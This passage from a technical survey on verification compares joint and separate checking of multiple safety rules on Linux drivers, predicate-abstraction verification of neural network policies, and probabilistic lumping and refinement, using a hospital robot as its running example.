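Method B sets a rule aside once it has caused at least ten refinements and at least twice as many as any other rule. On the Gigaset driver, it would probably set aside the device rule, which needs 75 refinements when checked alone, while no other rule needs more than five. Without the device rule, checking the other four rules together takes 63 seconds.

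Method C saves time when a joint run fails and leaves undecided many rules that have nothing to do with the module. Method A checks each of these rules in a new run and explores the same code every time. Method C uses a single run for all the rules that have not yet matched any of the module's code, and that run usually decides them all.

On the 51 hard modules, method D took 24 hours, compared with 36 for separate checks and 94 for joint checks without splitting. But it was faster than separate checks on only a third of the modules. Apel and colleagues note that their tool rebuilds its model from scratch for each new group of rules. Keeping parts of the old model might save more time.

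They then ran method D on 4,336 modules. The total time, including preparation, fell from 400 hours to 130, and 112 results were lost.

### Few rules apply to any one module

Most of the 14 rules were irrelevant to most of the modules. For example, a rule about USB devices is trivially true of a module that never uses one. Apel and colleagues chose the 250 modules at random from those with at least two relevant rules, and their counts imply an average of 2.6 relevant rules per module. More than half of the full set of 4,336 modules had no relevant rules. Apel and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate the speedup by adding irrelevant rules.

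The speedups therefore do not show what happens when 14 demanding constraints all apply to one system. The hospital robot's constraints all concern the same machine on every shift, and people can come near it anywhere. If ten parties wrote constraints like these, checking them together might be more like checking the Gigaset driver than checking the average module.

The rules also come from one source, the Linux Driver Verification project, and cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly locks, memory requests, and the release of resources that the module obtained earlier. Rules from a privacy officer and a fire officer would probably share less vocabulary than these do, and the theory suggests that unrelated vocabularies make a joint model grow faster. The programs are also ordinary C code, which suits lazy abstraction better than a neural policy does.

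### When one rule's predicates slow down the rest

Predicates that a joint run no longer needs can also hamper it. For example, the verifier might add thirty predicates while trying to prove one rule, then stop without proving it. If the predicates stay in the model, they keep dividing its abstract states while the verifier works on the other rules.

Mordan and Mutilin (2016), in *Checking Several Requirements at Once by CEGAR*, measured this effect with 17 rules for Linux modules. Their method is a refinement loop that tracks the time and predicates used for each rule. When the verifier finds a possible violation, the method adds the time since the previous one to the total for the rule concerned. If the alarm is false, the method also records which predicates the refinement adds for that rule. Once a rule has used 15 minutes or the verifier has found a real violation of it, the method drops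 the rule and can delete its predicates. If the run then makes no progress with another rule for 20 seconds, the verifier restarts with the remaining rules.

A 2016 experiment compared several ways of deleting predicates on 1,000 checking tasks, each built from a module that broke at least one rule.

| Method | Time (hours) | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, keep all predicates | 140 | 543 |
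| Joint, delete the dropped rule's predicates from states still to be explored | 118 | 610 |
| Joint, delete the dropped rule's predicates from all states | 122 | 590 |
| Joint, delete all rules' predicates from all states | 120 | 605 |
| Separate | 389 | 604 |

When the joint method kept every predicate, it missed about a tenth of the violations that separate checks found. When it deleted the dropped rule's predicates from the unexplored states, it found more violations than separate checks did and still took less than a third of the time. Deleting them from all states worked less well because a model can have millions of abstract states, of which only a few are unexplored.

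The verifier did almost as well when it threw away all the predicates after dropping a rule, including those of rules it was still checking. So on these tasks, most of the saving over separate checks probably came from exploring the code about twice instead of 17 times, and little from sharing predicates. However, every task contained at least one violation, so the verifier had to drop rules more often than it would on correct programs, which makes this test especially favourable to deletion.

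Shared predicates can also help. In a module for the GFS2 file system, the joint method found four violations in 700 to 800 seconds. Separate checks would have needed 1,400 to 1,500 seconds, over their 900-second limit. In another module, a separate check found a violation after about 830 seconds, but the joint method missed it because the rule reached its 900-second limit first.

Mordan and Mutilin also checked all 6,021 tasks from one version of the kernel, or about 102,000 combinations of task and rule. The elapsed time, including preparation, fell from 960 hours to 200. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Mordan and Mutilin (2015) report that the verifier's own processor time fell from 1,047 hours to 360. The fivefold gain in elapsed time therefore includes savings on preparation, and the verifier itself became about three times faster.

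In 2.17 per cent of the combinations, separate checks reached a result and the joint method did not. The reverse happened in 0.22 per cent. There was no combination for which one method found a proof and the other a violation. Some of the lost results come from rules of thumb that make the tool give up early. Removing the 100-second limit on the first stretch of a run, for example, could have recovered up to 48 per cent of the lost proofs for a given rule, but would have increased the total time by almost a third.

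### From 5 rules to 88

With many parties, how fast the checking time grows as rules are added matters more than the result for any fixed number of rules. In the workshop talk *Further Development of Methods for Verifying Several Properties at once*, Mordan (2016) reports tests with 5 to 30 rules on 4,044 tasks. One of the two joint methods deletes predicates as just described, and the other splits the rules during the run, much like method C.

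| Number of rules | Separate (hours) | Joint, deleting predicates (hours) | Joint, splitting the rules (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 173 | 43 | 101 |
| 10 | 378 | 121 | 172 |
| 20 | 722 | 216 | 288 |
| 30 | 1,074 | 364 | 377 |

The time for separate checks grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules, and neither joint method's time grew exponentially. The method that deletes predicates was four times as fast as separate checks with five rules and three times as fast with 30, while the splitting method went from 1.7 times as fast to nearly three times as fast.

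This steady growth depended on the safeguards. Without splitting, a joint run with 30 rules took 1,743 hours and lost 7 per cent of the results, while separate checks with the same kind of rule automata took 968 hours. The unsplit run was also easier than it sounds, because each task had an average of only 1.46 relevant rules and none had more than ten.

Mordan also tested how much time a verifier saves just by preparing each program once. Including preparation, separate runs took 1,701 hours. When one run prepared the program and then checked the 30 rules one after another, the total fell to 1,018 hours. Joint checking with splitting reduced the total to 424 hours. So slightly more than half of the saving came from avoiding repeated preparation, and the rest came from checking rules together.

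Knowing which rules are difficult also helps. Mordan divided the 30 rules by hand into 8 hard ones and 22 easy ones, and checked each group jointly. The method that deletes predicates then took 296 hours instead of 364 and lost fewer results. But this division relied on knowing how the rules had behaved on these same tasks, and Mordan found that a random division made checking much less efficient. A combined method that needs no such knowledge begins with a quick joint run and passes the undecided rules to slower methods. With 30 rules, it took 373 hours and decided slightly more cases than separate checks did.

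In the largest test, Mordan broke the 30 rules into 88 smaller ones. For example, a rule about locks became one rule against acquiring a lock twice and another against releasing it twice. Checking the rules separately took 3,061 hours, the method that deletes predicates took 563, and the splitting method took 1,123. The smaller rules often depend on the same facts, such as whether the program holds a lock, so breaking up the rules is more like one party writing a longer list of demands than like 58 new parties joining.

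### Starting with saved predicates

A verifier can also check constraints separately and carry predicates over from one run to the next. Each later run then starts with a precision found in earlier runs, which can save many refinements. Unsuitable predicates can waste time but can't produce a false proof, as is also true of predicates that a language model proposes.

In *Precision Reuse for Efficient Regression Verification*, Beyer, Löwe and colleagues (2013) verified successive versions of 62 Linux drivers. They saved the predicates from each version's proof and gave them to the verifier when it started on the next version. Over 4,193 checks, this reduced the number of refinements from about 90,000 to 5,200 and the total time from 83,000 seconds to 23,000. The average speedup was a factor of 4.3, and the verifier proved 30 cases that it could not prove without saved predicates.

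The method worked well even when the code changed a lot. Successive versions differed by 688 lines on average. When the team used only every fourth version, the average difference rose to 1,579 lines, but the speedup was still 3.0.

Reuse raised the total time to check one driver, mos7840, against the rule about memory requests and spinlocks from 1,700 seconds to 2,400. Part of the increase came from six additional versions that the verifier could now prove, but the versions it could already prove also took longer. The driver uses one variable as the counter for three different loops. The verifier stored predicates by function, so it applied predicates about the counter from some loops to all three.

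Beyer and Wendler (2013), in *Reuse of Verification Results*, checked each program twice without changing it, so that differences between versions would not affect the results. The verifier first proved 1,518 correct programs in 27,000 seconds. When it reused the predicates saved from that run, it proved 1,516 of them in 13,000 seconds. The two it failed to prove the second time had originally taken 480 and 680 seconds but now exceeded the 900-second limit. Three others took three to ten times as long.

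The second run checked each of these five programs against the same rule as the first, and the verifier didn't have to discover any new predicates. A likely reason for the slowdown, according to Beyer and Wendler, is that the second run applied the predicates on every path, while lazy abstraction in the first run may have used different predicates on different paths. Reuse also couldn't save much time, because the first run had spent less than four seconds on refinements for each program.

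Both 2013 experiments reused predicates within a single rule. Mordan and Mutilin's tests shared predicates between different rules, which is closer to the case of several parties, and had mixed results. A verifier that reuses one party's predicates for another should therefore also save the places where the first proof needed them. Otherwise a predicate that matters only in a few places, such as the hospital robot's *camera*, could double the number of abstract states everywhere else.

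## Experiments on neural policies

The Linux experiments checked ordinary code. When a verifier checks a neural policy, its solver queries also involve a network, which changes which simplified models are practical. A group centred on Saarland University has adapted predicate abstraction to neural policies in a series of papers since 2022. Each experiment checks one network acting in one world model against a single unsafe condition.

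### One copy of the network per query

The series began with *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022), which introduced policy predicate abstraction. This method keeps a transition only if the policy under test takes it, as in the earlier definition of an abstract transition.

The solver's formula for a transition uses the state variables as the network's inputs and requires the output for the chosen action to be the largest. Each hidden neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the solver may have to consider two cases for every neuron. The networks in these experiments have two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, so the largest has 128 hidden neurons and up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases.

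Each of these formulas covers one decision and contains one copy of the network. The main alternative, bounded model checking, searches directly for a bad run of a given length and needs a copy of the network for every step. In the 2022 block-stacking tests, it reached runs of only four to six steps in 12 hours. Listing every state that the policy can reach used up the 4 GB of memory on all but the simplest benchmark.

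Even with one copy, a general-purpose solver was usually too slow. Vinzent and colleagues got most of their speed by first allowing fractional values for the whole-number variables in their world models, such as the number of packages on a truck. The verifier passes this version of the query to Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. If there is no solution even with fractions, the transition doesn't exist. If Marabou finds a solution with 2.5 packages, the verifier runs the query again with at most 2 packages and with at least 3, and continues until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

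The benchmarks are small planning problems:

- In Blocksworld, the policy restacks blocks, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table.
- In the 8-puzzle, the policy slides numbered tiles, and certain tiles must never be in certain positions.
- In Transport, a truck delivers packages across a bridge and must not be overloaded while crossing.
- In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall.

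A proof must cover every permitted start state. There are 202 with six blocks, 4,139 with eight, 4,900 in the puzzle and more than 11.7 million in Transport.

### Why more predicates can save time

In 2022 the team still chose the predicates by hand. They used thresholds of the form "this variable is at least *c*" and added them step by step until the model distinguished every value. As they added predicates, the run time on most benchmarks fell to a minimum somewhere in the middle and then rose exponentially.

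With few predicates, each abstract state covers a wide range of network inputs, and the solver takes a long time to determine what the network does across them. Extra predicates narrow the range and make each query easier. They also remove transitions that exist only because the model is coarse, so the search reaches fewer abstract states. Eventually, though, adding predicates creates so many abstract states that the total verification time rises again.

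In Blocksworld, run time was lowest with 40 per cent of the full set of predicates for six blocks and 56 per cent for eight. At that point the model represented the positions of all the blocks exactly but left out the variables that count the cost of each move, and every start state was proved safe. Adding the remaining predicates increased the run time. They concerned only costs, which matter least to the unsafe condition.

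So a larger vocabulary does not always make verification slower. A second party's predicates might speed up a check if the model is still too coarse. But the cost variables resemble the vocabulary of a party with an unrelated concern. If that party's constraint were about costs, a joint model would have to include them, which would slow down the check on the blocks.

With many predicates, verifying the policy could take less time than computing an ordinary predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, because a fixed policy reaches far fewer states. Vinzent and colleagues caution that this depends on their networks being small. Racetrack was an exception where abstraction did not help, because the verifier proved nothing safe until the predicates distinguished every state.

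### When the policy causes the false alarm

Choosing predicates by hand isn't practical for a new policy, so in 2023 Vinzent and colleagues automated the choice with the refinement loop. They had to handle a kind of spurious counterexample that doesn't occur when a verifier ignores the policy.

Suppose the hospital robot always arrives at the fire door moving, and comes to rest there only if its policy picks "stop". The robot can carry up to 40 kg. Through an accident of training, the policy picks "stop" at the door whenever the load is above 30 kg. Every trip begins with a load of at most 10 kg, and the load doesn't change on the way, so the fire officer's constraint holds.

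A model that tracks only *stopped* and *door* puts all loads in the same group. The group "moving, at the door" includes a robot with a load of 35 kg, for which the network picks "stop", so there is an abstract transition to the forbidden state "stopped, at the door". When the verifier replays the run, the robot arrives with a load of 10 kg. Under the world model, it could stop there because the brakes work, but the network picks "go".

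Here, unlike in an ordinary false alarm, the world model allows the run. The alarm is false only because the policy chooses differently in two states that the simplified model has merged. Vinzent and colleagues call this policy-induced spuriousness. To remove it exactly, the verifier would need a predicate for the boundary between the states where the network picks "stop" and those where it doesn't. That boundary can be very complicated, so they approximate it.

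The main method, witness splitting, compares two concrete states. The replay reached the first, which has a load of 10 kg. The solver found the second, called the witness, to justify the abstract transition, and it has a load of 35 kg. The verifier then adds a predicate that separates them, "the load is below 35 kg". In the next round, the solver might find a new witness at 31 kg, and the verifier would add "the load is below 31 kg". After this split, the network never picks "stop" at the door in any state of the group that the robot can reach, so the proof succeeds.

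If the two states also differ in battery level and camera setting, the verifier adds a predicate for each of those variables, whether or not they affect the network's choice. It then works backwards along the run and adds the corresponding conditions on earlier states. One false alarm can therefore add several predicates.

An alternative method separates the reached state from every other state, for example with "the load is at most 9 kg" and "the load is at least 11 kg". It was faster on 11 of the easier problems, but witness splitting solved three more problems overall.

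For each alarm, the verifier checks only one concrete run against the policy. Determining with certainty whether the policy could follow the abstract run from any start state would require a formula with a copy of the network for every step, and policy predicate abstraction is meant to avoid such formulas. Because it checks only one run, the verifier can temporarily treat a real violation as a false alarm. Given enough time and memory, the loop still ends with the right answer, for the same reason that the basic refinement loop does on a finite model.

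### What the 2023 verifier could prove

Vinzent and colleagues tested the automated method on 27 policies, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe, found a real violation in six, and reached no result for the other seven. In the table, "cost-aware" policies account for the cost of moves. For unfinished runs, the last column gives the largest number of predicates reached.

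| Problem | Neurons per layer | Result | Time | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | safe | 8.6 seconds | 19 |
| 6 blocks | 16 | safe | 4.3 minutes | 40 |
| 8 blocks | 16 | safe | 8.1 hours | 64 |
| 8 blocks | 64 | none | over 12 hours | 14 |
| 8-puzzle | 32 | safe | 11.1 hours | 123 |
| 8-puzzle | 64 | safe | 11.7 hours | 128 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | safe | 6.2 minutes | 26 |
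| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 64 | safe | 7.0 hours | 29 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 64 | none | over 12 hours | 26 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | 32 | none | over 12 hours | 86 |

Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates based on these results, with some exceptions. The clearest exceptions are the two puzzle policies that needed 123 and 128 predicates, whose proofs both finished less than an hour before the time limit.

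The figure of 80 is a rough summary of these runs, and proofs for large networks can fail to finish with far fewer predicates. On the cost-aware four-block problem, the largest network needed only three more predicates than the smallest, but its proof took 68 times as long. Three of the seven unfinished runs, all on networks with 64 neurons per layer, had reached only 14 to 26 predicates.

The number of possible combinations also depends on what the predicates describe. Many are thresholds on a single variable. Eighty thresholds spread evenly over ten variables allow at most 9¹⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, compared with 2⁸⁰ for 80 independent facts.

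The same paper compared the method with nuXmv, a general-purpose verifier, by translating each network into nuXmv's input language. None of nuXmv's algorithms proved any policy safe. They did find violations, and on three of the six unsafe policies at least one algorithm was 10 to 100 times faster than witness splitting.

The search order also made a large difference. The verifier first checks abstract states that differ from the forbidden ones in the fewest predicates, and it stops as soon as it finds a bad run. Without this ordering, it solved seven fewer problems.

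### How much of the vocabulary comes from the policy

The false alarm about the robot's load produced predicates that describe the network. The fire officer never mentioned them, and they have nothing to do with doors or brakes. A policy therefore adds its own predicates to the proof, beyond those that come from the parties.

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues measured the size of this vocabulary. They ran the method ten times on each problem and separately counted the predicates added because of policy-induced false alarms.

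| Problem | Neurons per layer | Predicates in total | Added because of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 64 | 20 | 6 |
| 6 blocks | 16 | 38 | 18 |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 62 | 27 |
| 8-puzzle | 16 | 48 | 34 |
| 8-puzzle | 32 | 126 | 29 |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | 16 | 48 | 30 |

Across the 16 policies with results, the policy accounted for 23 to 71 per cent of the predicates, typically about half. The share didn't grow steadily with network size.

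The paper also reports an attempt to shrink this vocabulary. Before splitting a group, the verifier tested which variables could change the network's choice near the witness, and added predicates only for those. For the eight-block policy in the table, the number of policy predicates fell from 27 to 11, but the total stayed at 62 because the loop added more predicates for ordinary false alarms. The total also changed little on most other problems, which suggests that these proofs need a certain amount of detail however the verifier finds it.

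No selection method was consistently the fastest. On nine of the 16 problems, even choosing variables and thresholds at random took the same order of magnitude of time on average as the best method. Run times also varied greatly between repetitions, so a single run is weak evidence about how long a proof will take. The time depended on which false alarm the search found first and which witness the solver returned. For every method, the standard deviation was about as large as the average on at least half of the problems. A cost-aware six-block policy with 32 neurons per layer took 22 minutes to verify in the other 2023 paper, but almost nine hours on average over ten runs in the workshop paper, with each timeout counted as 24 hours.

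### Bounding the probability of an unsafe state

The methods from 2022 and 2023 consider only the worst case when outcomes depend on chance. If a block might slip, the verifier allows for it slipping every time, so it can't distinguish a policy that fails once in a thousand runs from one that nearly always fails. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to check whether the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state stays below a limit. The probability must stay below the limit from every permitted start state, even with the worst outcome wherever the world model allows several without giving their probabilities.

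When a constraint limits the probability of failure, a counterexample may need several bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. This creates another way for an alarm to be false. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the simplified model has two bad runs, each with a probability of 0.2. One can happen only if the robot sets out with a load of 5 kg, and the other only if the load is 9 kg. Both loads belong to the same abstract start state, so the probabilities add up to 0.4 in the model. But the robot carries only one load on any trip, so the real probability is never above 0.2. To remove the alarm, the verifier splits the abstract start state with the predicate "the load is at most 5 kg".

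The policy can cause this kind of false alarm too. The world model might allow both runs from the same start state, while the network follows them only from different start states. The 2026 method therefore checks for four kinds of false alarm. Either the world model or the policy can make a single run impossible, or give a set of runs too little probability from any one start state. The method can add predicates in response to each kind.

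The tests used versions of Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport in which chance affects safety. For example, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and packages sometimes fall when the truck loads more than one. The results therefore can't be compared directly with those from 2023. The verifier narrowed the range for the worst-case probability until it was at most 0.05 wide, again with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB.

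Some policies also had an applicability filter, which restricts the network to actions that are possible in the current state. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, had added support for such filters and made verification with them almost as fast as without them.

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Filter | Probability of an unsafe state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
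| 4 blocks | 16 | no | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | no | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | 32 | yes | 0.17 to 0.44 | unfinished |
| Transport | 16 and 32 | with and without | 0.10 to 1 | unfinished |

The verifier finished on 16 of the 32 problems. On ten of these, the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 0.95. On the other six, the verifier narrowed this probability to a small range that lay between 0.17 and 0.41. Ten of the 16 unfinished runs showed only that the probability was at least 0.10. The results show that the method can measure risk, but none of the policies came close to a level of risk that a hospital would accept.

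Adding probabilities to the transitions took little extra time, but checking the counterexamples was often much harder. On eight problems, the verifier had to collect more than 10,000 abstract runs before their total probability was large enough to matter, and it didn't finish on six of those problems. Filters made this worse, and it didn't finish on nine of the 13 problems with a filter. The 2026 results include probabilities and times but not predicate counts, so they don't show whether the limit of about 80 predicates has changed.

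General-purpose tools did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues translated the policies for five established probabilistic model checkers. Only Storm solved any of the problems, and it solved just one, in 180 seconds. The new method took less than 80 seconds.

### What such a limit would mean for many parties

None of these experiments checks constraints from several parties, so any conclusion about such constraints is an inference. As a rough guide, the proof for the six-block policy with 16 neurons per layer needed 38 predicates on average, 18 because of the policy and 20 for other reasons. Suppose several parties each had an equally demanding constraint, and the practical limit really was 80.

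| Constraints | Joint model, nothing shared | Joint model, policy predicates shared | Each separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 58 | 38 |
| 3 | 114 | 78 | 38 |
| 4 | 152 | 98 | 38 |
| 10 | 380 | 218 | 38 |

A joint model would reach the limit after two or three constraints, while separate models would never reach it. Each proof of this size takes 92 seconds on average, so ten would take about 15 minutes.

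Different parties' constraints may need different predicates to describe the policy. In witness splitting, the verifier looks for differences in the network's choices only where a particular constraint raises an alarm. The predicate "the load is below 31 kg" helps with the fire officer's constraint because the network's choice at the fire door depends on the load. An alarm about the camera would lead the verifier to other states, where the network's choice may depend on other variables.

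A joint model might also do worse here than in the Linux experiments, because CPAchecker used lazy abstraction there, whereas policy predicate abstraction tracks every predicate everywhere. In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues listed lazy abstraction as a possible improvement. The practical limit might also be lower than 80 if the parties' predicates are unrelated facts instead of thresholds on shared variables.

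Sharing works better when parties care about the same event and disagree only about how likely it should be allowed to be. The 2026 method can test one limit after another in a single run and keep the predicates it has already found. For the four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer, six separate runs for limits between 0 and 0.5 took 12 hours in total, while one combined run settled all six limits in 2.1 hours. Some of the separate runs were unnecessary, because a proof for the limit 0.2 also covers 0.3 and 0.5. But the two runs that are enough to settle all six limits, for 0.1 and 0.2, still took four hours together.

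Vinzent and colleagues (2022) considered building one large model of the policy's behaviour that could be used to answer any question about safety. This is possible in principle if the model covers all start states, but then the verifier can no longer ignore states that the policy never reaches from the permitted start states. They found that the method is practical only if the verifier ignores those states. Parties who agree on the start states could still share one model of the reachable states, provided that its predicates were detailed enough for all of them.

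### Other ways to divide a policy's states

Other verifiers divide the states into regions without using predicates from a constraint. Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If the region is too large, it can overlap the forbidden states even though the policy is safe. The usual remedy is to split the starting region into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation for each.

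*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) points out that splitting the set of states scales poorly as the number of state variables grows. If the verifier cuts the range of each variable into four, three variables give 64 pieces and ten give about a million. Marzari and colleagues note that repeated splitting can require exponentially many calls to the verifier even for a check on a single decision. The 2024 paper's algorithm, CARV, uses the safety constraint to decide where to calculate more precisely. Different parties' constraints would need precision in different places, so CARV also seems better suited to checking constraints one at a time.

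Another approach is to fit the policy to the partition. Trainify, a 2022 method described in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), trains the network to pick the same action in every state of a group. Policy-induced false alarms then can't occur, and the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network. If the policy can't meet its requirements with the current groups, Trainify divides the groups further and trains again.

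When there are many parties, this moves the problem of detail from the verifier's model to the policy. The hospital robot has to slow down near people and switch its camera off in wards. If it can respond only to the group it is in, the groups must distinguish both *near* and *ward*. Separate models can still keep each proof small, but the policy's partition must include every distinction that any party needs the policy to act on.

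*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* takes a third approach, which leaves most of the policy unchanged. Its method, ReachECO, tries to verify the policy by reachability analysis and uses the failures to find regions where the policy needs a different action. It then builds those corrections into the policy and verifies it again. Each repair produces a new policy, so if the safety officer's check leads to a repair near a ward entrance, the verifier has to prove the camera constraint again.

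## Experiments on probabilistic models and planning

When a constraint limits the probability of a violation, a verifier that merges states has to preserve probabilities as well as predicates. Experiments on network protocols and computer clusters suggest that fitting the simplified model to a single question usually saves time overall, even including the time spent building the model. None of these experiments involves neural policies or stakeholders.

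### Lumping

A Markov chain is a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each possible next one. A fixed policy gives a Markov chain if the world model assigns a probability to everything the policy doesn't decide. Each state is labeled with the predicates that are true in it.

Lumping merges the states of a Markov chain into blocks. Two states can share a block if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each block. This is the probabilistic version of a bisimulation, so checking the smaller chain gives exactly the same answers as checking the full one. Partition refinement finds the blocks by starting with states grouped by their labels and splitting a group whenever its members differ in their probability of moving into another group.

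Suppose the hospital robot moves the same way whether its camera is on or off. If the labels include *camera*, every position needs at least two blocks. If the verifier is only checking how likely the robot is to stop at the fire door, it can drop that label and merge the blocks that differ only in whether the camera is on.

Katoen, Kemna and colleagues (2007), in *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking*, tested two kinds of lumping, one that keeps every label and one fitted to a single formula. For the question "how likely is the robot to reach the fire door before it enters a ward?", the fitted version begins with three blocks: states where this is impossible, states where it is certain, and all the others. Only the last block needs further splitting. If the question has a time limit, the certain block shrinks to states where the robot is already at the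 door, because a robot that is certain to arrive eventually may still arrive too late.

### Every label or one question

The most direct comparison uses a protocol in which several processes toss coins to decide which one may use a shared resource, and computes the probability that process 1 gets it first. The measured times include the time spent on lumping.

| Processes | States | Blocks, all labels | Blocks, fitted | Seconds, no lumping | Seconds, all labels | Seconds, fitted |
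|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27,600 | 5,224 | 785 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 308,800 | 18,501 | 2,159 | 0.84 | 3.0 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3,377,344 | no result | 5,166 | 9.6 | over 10,000 | 7.1 |

With five processes, lumping that kept all labels made the chain 17 times smaller but took more than three times as long as checking the original. Fitted lumping made the chain 143 times smaller and saved about 40 per cent of the time.

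The difference was larger for a server that visits 15 stations in turn, where the question was whether station 1 would be served before any other. Lumping with all labels merged no states, while lumping fitted to the question reduced 737,280 states to 45 and the time from 32 seconds to 0.6. The formula mentions all 15 stations, but checking it only requires distinguishing station 1 from the rest, so a formula with many labels doesn't always need a detailed model.

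Katoen and colleagues also asked three questions about one workstation cluster with 2,373,652 states. This is closer to the case where several parties check the same system.

| Question | Blocks | Seconds, no lumping | Seconds with lumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does service fall below the minimum within 40 time units? | 226,787 | 121 | 46 |
| Does service go from minimum to premium between 20 and 40 time units? | 278,890 | 143 | 61 |
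| How often is service premium in the long run? | 1,187,597 | 103 | 200 |

Lumping more than halved the time for the two questions with time limits but nearly doubled it for the long-run question, so a smaller model is not always quicker to check. Katoen and colleagues explain that their numerical method can need many more iterations on the lumped chain.

Earlier experiments by other researchers on requirements without probabilities had found that lumping took longer than it saved. Katoen and colleagues attribute the difference in their results to the extra work of calculating probabilities, which leaves more time to save. The largest gain was on a protocol that hides who sent a message. For a calculation with limits on both the number of steps and the number of messages, lumping cut the time from 86 minutes to 0.16 seconds. In a protocol for electing a leader, lumping reduced 196,622 states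 to 10 but saved no time, because checking the original took only 0.17 seconds.

### Sharing one lumped model

Lumping that keeps all labels has an advantage when there are many parties, because a verifier does it once and can then check every party's formula on the result. Fitted lumping has to be redone for each formula.

With five processes, lumping with all labels took 2.88 seconds, and each check on the resulting shared model took 0.12 seconds. Fitted lumping and its check together took 0.51 seconds. If every formula took equally long, the shared model would be faster overall from about the eighth formula onwards. With six processes, however, the shared model was still unfinished after 10,000 seconds, enough time for about 1,400 fitted checks. The estimate also assumes that new parties bring no new labels, which would make the shared model larger.

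Dehnert, Katoen and Parker point out that both kinds of lumping typically need the entire reachable state space before they can merge any states. This drawback matters more for AI policies. In the tests on neural policies, listing those states used up the available memory on nearly every benchmark. A refinement loop avoids this by starting with a coarse model.

### Refinement with probabilities

A Markov decision process extends a Markov chain by allowing several options in a state, each with its own probabilities. A guarantee has to hold for the worst choice of options. Some options come from the world model, such as a pedestrian who may turn either way. Others appear because the verifier merged states with different probabilities.

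Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.01 at each step on a dry floor and 0.05 on a wet one. Its route has ten steps, one of them wet, so the chance of at least one slip is about 13 per cent. A simplified model that merges wet and dry floors has to allow either probability at every step. Its worst case is therefore ten wet steps, with a 40 per cent chance of at least one slip. If the safety officer's limit is 20 per cent, this is a false alarm. To remove it, the loop needs predicates that record where the floor is wet and whether the robot has already crossed the wet part.

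No single run that contains a slip has a probability above 20 per cent, so the counterexample has to be a set of paths, as in the probabilistic tests on neural policies. *Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) applies this idea to predicate abstraction. Its simplified model gives an upper bound on the worst-case probability of an error. If the bound is above the limit, the tool collects paths until their combined probability exceeds the limit, then checks whether they are possible in the full model. When a path isn't possible, the tool uses interpolation to find new predicates.

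Collecting paths can take a long time, as it did for some neural policies. Other researchers avoid this step by turning the simplified model into a game between two players. One player makes the choices that belong to the world model, and the other makes the choices created by merging states. The game gives both a lower and an upper bound, and a wide gap between them shows where the model needs more detail.

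*A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) considers a broad class of safety requirements that can place one probability limit inside another. The paper shows that some violations have no counterexample in the form of a set of paths, a tree or a plain Markov chain. It instead uses small Markov decision processes as counterexamples, each with a record of how its states correspond to those of the simplified model. If the full model cannot reproduce the behaviour in the same way, the counterexample is false.

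Finding the smallest such counterexample is NP-complete. Finding one from which nothing can be removed takes only polynomial time, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the model. The ordinary refinement loop involves a similar compromise, since finding the smallest split is also too hard in general.

*Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (2025) presents a newer method in which the abstraction deals only with probabilities and the refinement deals only with what the program's steps do. The refinement can therefore use existing techniques for non-probabilistic programs without modification.

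### When more detail tightens the bounds

In the ordinary refinement loop, every refinement removes at least one false alarm, but in a probabilistic model, a finer partition can fail to tighten the bounds or even loosen them. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) identifies a condition under which refinement is guaranteed to work.

The systems studied have continuous quantities such as position and temperature. A verifier divides the states into small regions. For each region and action, it stores a set of possible probability distributions over the next region, because states in the same region can behave slightly differently. The condition for convergence, called vanishing ambiguity, is that the distributions in each set become more and more alike as the regions shrink. If it holds, the upper and lower bounds both converge on the true probability,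 and the refinement loop reaches any desired accuracy in finite time.

A common construction, which gives each possible next region its own interval of probabilities, doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a person's next position is equally likely to be anywhere along a stretch of about one metre, which the verifier divides into ten bands. Each band's true probability is about 0.1, but the verifier knows the person's current position only to within one band, so most intervals run from 0 to 0.2. The worst case that fits these intervals puts nearly all the probability in the half of the stretch nearest the robot. With 20 narrower bands, the intervals run from 0 to 0.1, and the worst case is just as bad.

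Set-valued abstractions avoid this by dividing the random disturbance into small parts and recording which neighbouring bands each part can lead to. Probability can then shift only between neighbours, and the distance between neighbours shrinks as the bands get narrower. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this construction satisfies their condition.

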